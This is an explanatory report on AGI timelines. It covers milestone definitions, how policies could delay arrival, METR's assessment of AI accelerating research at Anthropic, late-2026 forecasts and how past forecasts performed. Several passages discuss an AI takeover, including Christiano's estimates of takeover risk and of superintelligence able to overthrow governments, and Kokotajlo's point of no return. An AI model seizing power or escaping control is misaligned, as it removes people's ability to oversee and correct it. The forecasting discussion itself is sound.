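# Can anyone change when advanced AI arrives? Individual action, collective choices and the forecasts

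## What would it mean to change the date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, mainly by training ever larger models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text, images and other data. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when someone will succeed. AGI will arrive only if people build it, and they can build it faster or slower, or decide not to. Whether anyone's decisions noticeably change the date is a muddled question, partly because "the date" can mean several things.

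The term "AGI" is older than any of these companies. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the remaining distance to AGI.

### Which milestone?

People who give dates for AGI often have different achievements in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, treats AGI as a family of definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning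 and memory. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades performance from emerging to superhuman and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, grades generality and autonomy separately. It has no single threshold for AGI, so anyone who uses it to forecast a date has to choose a level first.

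Some definitions also include conditions that have little to do with ability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If a company had a system that met every other condition but kept it in-house, AGI would not yet have arrived by this definition.

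*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. One of Karnofsky's more detailed tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. A system could also qualify if it sped up science enormously but was poor at much else, so transformative AI could come before AGI. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, in part because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound modest.

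Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters have also defined narrower milestones before that point, which concern AI research itself. The milestones below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), except that the wording of the researcher milestone comes from the group's November 2026 revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues).

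| Milestone | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Be good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones in the world |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's top human researcher by twice the margin that separates that person from the median researcher |
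| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The SAR milestone matters well beyond research departments because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same, with less and less human involvement. A company with an SAR might quickly reach the milestones in the lower rows of the table, or it might stall for lack of computing power. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both outcomes.

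The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, for which the even chance came in 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. One difference is that only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without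 major disruption. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones is much larger than a delay of months or even years, so a claim that some action "moves AGI back" means little unless the speaker specifies the milestone.

### In the laboratory, in use, and past recall

Even a single milestone can have more than one date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. These dates can be far apart. After American factories first adopted electricity, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

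Different decisions affect different dates. A government that banned the sale of a very capable system would delay its wide use but not the day it first ran. The developer could still use it for research, which is the use that matters most for what comes next. Some surveys define their dates in a way that such decisions can't change. Grace and colleagues asked when 39 specific tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the work within a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether it would choose to, so the date would be the same even if every laboratory declined.

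For people worried about losing control of AI, the date that matters is the point of no return. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo described it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He doubted that it would be a single day and expected people to lose influence over a longer period. It could come when a dangerous system is deployed, when its training finishes, or years earlier if less advanced systems had already set events on a bad course. He also thought it reasonably likely to come before economic growth visibly speeds up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay on that November's forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) also distinguishes this point from the arrival of particular capabilities, physical effects and an open takeover by AI. On this view, a policy that delays the first wave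 of job losses by five years may not delay the point of no return at all.

### A date is a spread of probabilities

Careful forecasters give a timeline as a probability distribution over the dates when a defined milestone might be reached, rather than as a single year. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He has since revised this forecast. The 10% date was five years before the median and the 90% date more than fifty years after it, so the median alone doesn't show the long tail of scenarios in which full automation proves very hard. Changing the date means shifting all or part of such a distribution.

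A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that AGI has not yet arrived and that each year carries the same chance *p* that it will. The chance that it still has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the median wait is the *t* at which this equals one half:

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

If advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 3.1 years. If a policy permanently cuts that yearly chance to 18%, the median wait rises to about 3.5 years, a delay of about 4.6 months. The chance of arrival within three years falls from 49% to 45%.

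A cut in the yearly chance of AGI has to last to have much effect. If the chance drops from 20% to 18% for one year and then returns to 20%, the median arrival date moves by only about 1.3 months. When the yearly chance is 2%, a lasting cut of the same proportion, to 1.8%, adds nearly four years to a median wait of 34 years. The same proportional cut therefore delays AGI far less when it is near, although each month of delay may then be worth more. In reality, the yearly chance is not constant, and most forecasters expect it to rise for a while as investment grows and AI helps with the research, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions.

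Suppose a policy is meant to lower the yearly chance of AGI arriving from 20% to 18%. If AGI then arrives in 2030, nobody will be able to tell from the date whether the policy worked, because we observe only one arrival and 2030 is compatible with either chance. Evidence that someone changed the date has to come from how their action affected the things that produce AI progress.

### The four inputs and who controls them

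*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system's capabilities as depending on the computing power used to train it (compute) and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of capability requires. By one measure, matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. Human researchers and, increasingly, AI systems produce these improvements. The four inputs are therefore compute, algorithms, human researchers, and AI that does research. Data matters too, and can become a bottleneck in the paper's fuller model.

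AI that does research closes a loop, because better algorithms yield more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. The condition is

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly changes the pace of further improvements, *b* is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises that pace, and *c* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability. In most industries *a* is well below 1, since the easy ideas go first, and the product *b* × *c* has to make up the difference. In September 2026 they estimated that each additional point on a standard index of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since the launch of coding agents was 9%, and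 they thought it was rising.

Acceleration can fall short of that condition and still be large. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

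More groups control compute than any other input. Chip makers, power suppliers and investors determine how much there is, AI companies divide it between training, experiments and customers, and governments can restrict chip exports or refuse permits for data centres. Anyone who has an idea for an algorithm can publish it or keep it secret. Companies clearly think that secrecy works for a time, since Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Human research is the one input that an individual controls directly, by choosing where to work and on what, though companies set the salaries and governments issue the visas. AI that does research belongs at first to the company that trained it, which decides how much compute to give it.

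The inputs to AI progress, such as researchers and compute, cannot be freely substituted for one another. If experiments need a lot of compute and compute is scarce, another hundred researchers, human or artificial, will spend much of their time waiting for it. An actor's influence depends on whether it controls the input that currently limits progress, and that input can change from year to year.

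### Compared with what?

Someone who controls an input to AI development changes the date only through the counterfactual effect of their actions, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. If a team publishes a new training method in March that a rival would have published in June, it has brought the method forward by three months, however brilliant the work. It has brought AGI forward by less than that, unless the method was the only thing holding it up. Replaceability limits the effect of abstaining in the same way, because a researcher who resigns removes only the difference between their own work and their replacement's.

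Collective action can have a large effect even when each participant alone would have almost none, because it changes what the would-be replacements do. If any of a thousand people could fill a vacancy, one person's refusal changes almost nothing, since another can take the job, but if all of them refuse, the post stays empty. Laws and agreements between companies work in this way.

Forecasts seldom show how much an action would change the date. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular course of action would alter that chance. That takes a conditional forecast, which holds only under a stated assumption, and preferably two with different assumptions. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided that no substantial deliberate slowdown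 takes place. In the same post they called for a pause. The forecast describes what they expect without a pause, and the appeal is an attempt to change that outcome, so the two are consistent, though critics of such forecasters sometimes see a contradiction.

Arguments about changing the date most often go wrong by confusing three questions: whether the date can move at all, who could move it, and whether moving it would be good. "If I don't build it, someone else will" is a claim about one person or one company, but people regularly offer it as proof that nobody could slow AI down. Others believe that delay would cause deaths, or prevent them, and let that belief shape their view of whether delay is possible. An answer to one question need not settle the others. A person might think that governments could delay AGI by a decade but should not, or that a delay would be very good but nobody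 able to bring it about will try.

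## What do the forecasts of late 2026 say?

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human experts moved sharply in November 2026, mostly because of METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had brought their dates forward, some of them to 2027. Surveys and forecasting platforms, which had collected their answers months or years earlier, gave dates between 2028 and 2050. The gap is partly due to people forecasting different things, but much of it comes from disagreement about how AI progress works.

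### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks with data that outsiders rarely see. Mowshowitz quotes their list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

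Anthropic's technical documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anyone who saw only the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted that the public evidence allowed it.

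METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. METR does not think that AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

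In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) criticised similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

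A larger worry is that the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, which AI companies can train their models on heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Three of them, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress among these models was two to three times as fast as among earlier ones. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

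METR's doubling comes on top of that earlier speed-up, since its baseline period already includes the first reasoning models. It has the same weakness, because progress may be slower on messier work that a program can't grade. METR adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

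Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages, and refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them partly on commercial grounds. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, ETV Bharat reports. That counts against any suspicion that Anthropic wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

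The assessment covers only Anthropic, and a doubling at one company does not imply one across the industry. Most of the forecasts that followed rely on Anthropic as a guide to what the leading developer can do.

### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

A company has to do far more than double the speed of its researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra explains why, measuring capability by "effective compute", which is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

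If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to supply half a unit of progress a year. To reach two units a year while compute still supplies half a unit, algorithms have to supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the progress at the start, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

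Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

*rate of algorithmic progress* ∝ √(*labour* × *experiment compute*)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling this rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra guesses that AI is now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She means something closer to each researcher fitting ten days of work and thought into each calendar day than to each having a team of ten.

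Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 times that staff reported. The match is weak support, because METR puts little trust in the polls and Cotra thinks the true figure could be much higher or lower. Her result also depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If labour had only a third of the weight, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour. A gain that large is hard to believe, so anyone who thinks experiments are the main constraint has a reason to doubt either METR's doubling or AI's share in it.

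Cotra writes that if better AI makes researchers faster still, and faster researchers build better AI, what she calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She does not attach a probability to this. Anthropic wrote in the papers for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

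### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to forecast when AI would reach its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from everything else. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies about 80% of the speed-up, the AI-driven part is a factor of roughly 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published in April 2025, and far ahead of the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November.

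The group then tried several ways of getting from the acceleration to a date.

The simplest forecast concerns research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent rate of improvement, with no further acceleration, until AI qualified as an SAR. This gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters.

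A second method assumes that the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff will keep growing exponentially. It gives mid-2028, the latest date in the set. Lifland and colleagues suspect that an exponential curve is too cautious but that the self-reports are too optimistic.

Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development happens at each level of automation, from light assistance upwards. Extending the trend in that graph gives a date of late 2027. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd did much the same and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year.

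Another extrapolation uses how much each additional point on the capability index adds to the speed of software research. The group argues that this gain per point must have been rising, because otherwise AI could not have sped up research so much so recently. If the gain keeps rising in a straight line, the staff's figures imply an SAR in December 2027. The date moves to July 2027 if all of the meaningful acceleration came in the past year.

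Lifland and colleagues also used a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson. It gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements can sustain runaway progress without more hardware. An SAR would come first, sometime in 2027.

Finally, the group returned to its full simulation, which models many possible futures with different parameters. It kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration in November 2026. The median date for an SAR in those runs was February 2027. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because this ruled out many of the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

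After weighing these results, all the forecasters in the group thought that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and the AI Futures Project had described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before.

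The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several depend on METR's estimate, and others on figures that Anthropic's staff produced about their own work. The February 2027 date is the weakest, because it comes from keeping only the runs that match a result to which the model had given a very low probability. A model that was so wrong in August may not be reliable about the following spring. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main result.

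The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is harder to dismiss. It depends only on the current pace lasting about another year, not on AI speeding up research any further. It is unclear whether rising scores on well-specified tasks bring a good researcher's judgement.

### Others who moved, and how far

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is usually cautious about near-term predictions. In an interview on 16 November (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that within a year AI developers could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

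He based part of his reasoning on mathematics. In a lecture in Toronto, he argued that AI had brought more advances to the field in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more held back by shortages of compute, but the companies are investing far more in automating it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026) also reports that he thinks progress cannot continue at this pace for ever, but sees "really no evidence" that it will slow in the next four years.

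Christiano also gave several estimates of the risk of an AI takeover that month, which are easy to mistake for arrival dates. He told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates depend on both when advanced AI arrives and whether people could keep control of it. His clearest statement on capability alone is vaguer than his one-in-three estimate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that systems much better than humans at almost everything will exist in a year.

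Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He left a wide margin because a small error in the rate of exponential growth can move the date a long way. He also thought that METR's report should not have changed so many minds, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing this kind of acceleration. But it surprised at least one researcher who follows the subject closely, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

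Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, made his own forecast that month, writing that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like that. Patel partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on present systems being able to do most jobs.

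A month earlier, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, had said that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away. He also called AI's abilities "spiky" because, he said, AI was already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways but sometimes lacked common sense. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports both remarks.

### Panels, platforms and sceptics

Groups of forecasters generally give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. Someone who held both of the expert medians would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%)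 and would reach an even chance some years later.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, has a more recent date of 2042, against that survey's 2047.

The dates were much earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In late July 2026, it gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had forecast each date. The second question sets a harder test, which includes assembling a complicated model car, so its date is partly a forecast about robots.

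Some individual researchers also expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

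Other critics reject the reasoning behind the early dates without offering their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, faster gains on a capability index do not mean that human-level AI will arrive sooner. Ramez Naam disputes the evidence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although its models were improving on other tests. Both arguments predate METR's report. Naam's is more vulnerable to it, because METR measured a speed-up in unreleased models, but an index of well-specified tasks cannot settle a dispute about open-ended research.

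Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", a remark repeated in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. He was attacking the scenario's narrative, well before METR had any figures from inside Anthropic, so his remark has little bearing on the newer forecasts.

The table sets the main forecasts side by side, from the most recent to the oldest.

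| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Method and assumptions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Personal judgement | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | The same; also full automation | Personal judgement | About 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
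| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Personal judgement; AI speeds up its own development | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Personal judgement; no slowdown | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, to Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Personal judgement; no slowdown | One in three within a year |
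| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Extrapolations, simulation and judgement; no substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | 6 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Naive extrapolation; acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Turner, in NDTV | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Personal judgement | Possible in 12–18 months |
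| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Combined predictions of users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Combined predictions of users | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, on sale and at limited cost | Panel median; AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, on sale and at limited cost | Group median; AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
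| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Survey of AI researchers; science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |

### Why the dates differ

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. TED-AI has to match top experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI only has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, yet TED-AI has by far the earlier date. The institute's conditions on sale and cost might add a few years, but hardly twenty.

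The panel also answered half a year before METR's report, and some members may have since changed their minds. But Kokotajlo moved the date by which he gives an SAR a 50% chance by only a year or two in response to the report. The median expert would have to move more than ten times as far to agree with him.

Definitions matter more within a single source. Metaculus users' forecasts for two definitions of general AI are four years apart. If capabilities are as uneven as Turner describes, a system could meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another.

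Comparing medians can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that 20% and 50% are not hugely different probabilities for such an important event, and that either is high enough to call for a serious plan. Yet the median dates for these two views are more than a decade apart.

What remains is mostly a dispute about feedback, meaning how far faster AI research leads to still faster AI research. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that AGI is 24 years away at the old pace of progress, which is roughly the median expert's view. If the pace doubles and then stays constant, AGI arrives in 12 years, in late 2038. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the progress made after *t* years, counted in years at the old pace, is

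2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 24 after about 3.2 years, so AGI arrives in early 2030. Doubling every year is roughly how fast AI-driven acceleration would have grown if it rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the two values that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their simulation. Two people could therefore agree on how much progress AGI still requires and on what METR measured, yet have forecasts almost nine years apart because only one of them expects the acceleration to keep growing.

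Feedback makes less difference to someone who thinks AGI needs little further progress. If AGI were only three years away at the old pace, it would take a year and a half if the pace doubled once, and about one year if the pace kept doubling.

Nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each index point raised research productivity by 9%. That gain was rising, but it was still below the 15% they thought necessary. By extrapolating gains per index point, the AI Futures Project in effect assumes that the rise will continue. If the gain stops short of 15%, AI could still make research several times faster, but each further speed-up would need more people or more compute.

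A shortage of compute for experiments is the most obvious thing that could stop it. Cotra's model already includes this constraint, and Christiano expects it to matter more in machine learning than in mathematics. METR found no sign that algorithms, data or either kind of compute would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more information and has little confidence in the conclusion. Even if that forecast is correct, a bottleneck could still appear in 2028, which is early enough to disrupt many paths to superintelligence but perhaps too late to prevent an SAR.

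The research-taste extrapolation predicts an SAR in 2027 even if progress doesn't accelerate further, so people who expect a long wait need more than an argument against runaway feedback. They have to argue that progress will slow, that Anthropic's gains on checkable tasks do not improve research judgement, or, as LeCun does, that this kind of AI cannot reach that level.

Some of these disagreements could narrow within a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

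## How well have forecasts done, and what do they assume people will do?

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check who forecast its date well. But forecasters also make smaller predictions, about test scores, revenue or the use of AI at work, and many of these can now be checked. Most of those for 2025 and 2026 were too cautious.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. Todd thinks that people would have forecast well if, when company leaders promised something in six months, they had expected it in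 six to 18 months.

Some of his comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
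| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it and may need years, but Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had put the chance of a Millennium-level result by the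 end of 2027 at only 7%.

He blames his errors mainly on two habits. After AI started to improve faster in 2024, he forecast progress between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI may be only a few doublings away from solving a test on which it now scores almost nothing.

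Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His measures also tend to rise together. If AI improves unexpectedly fast, every forecast in the table looks too low at once, so the five rows are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but that conclusion concerns the same panel and rests on much the same evidence. The panel has partly adjusted, since the institute found that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the following spring.

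Forecasts over a single year have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the best model got 40.7%. The same respondents were fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected FrontierMath scores below 32% a year later. Small errors in a growth rate compound over a longer horizon, but that may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two groups were made up of different people.

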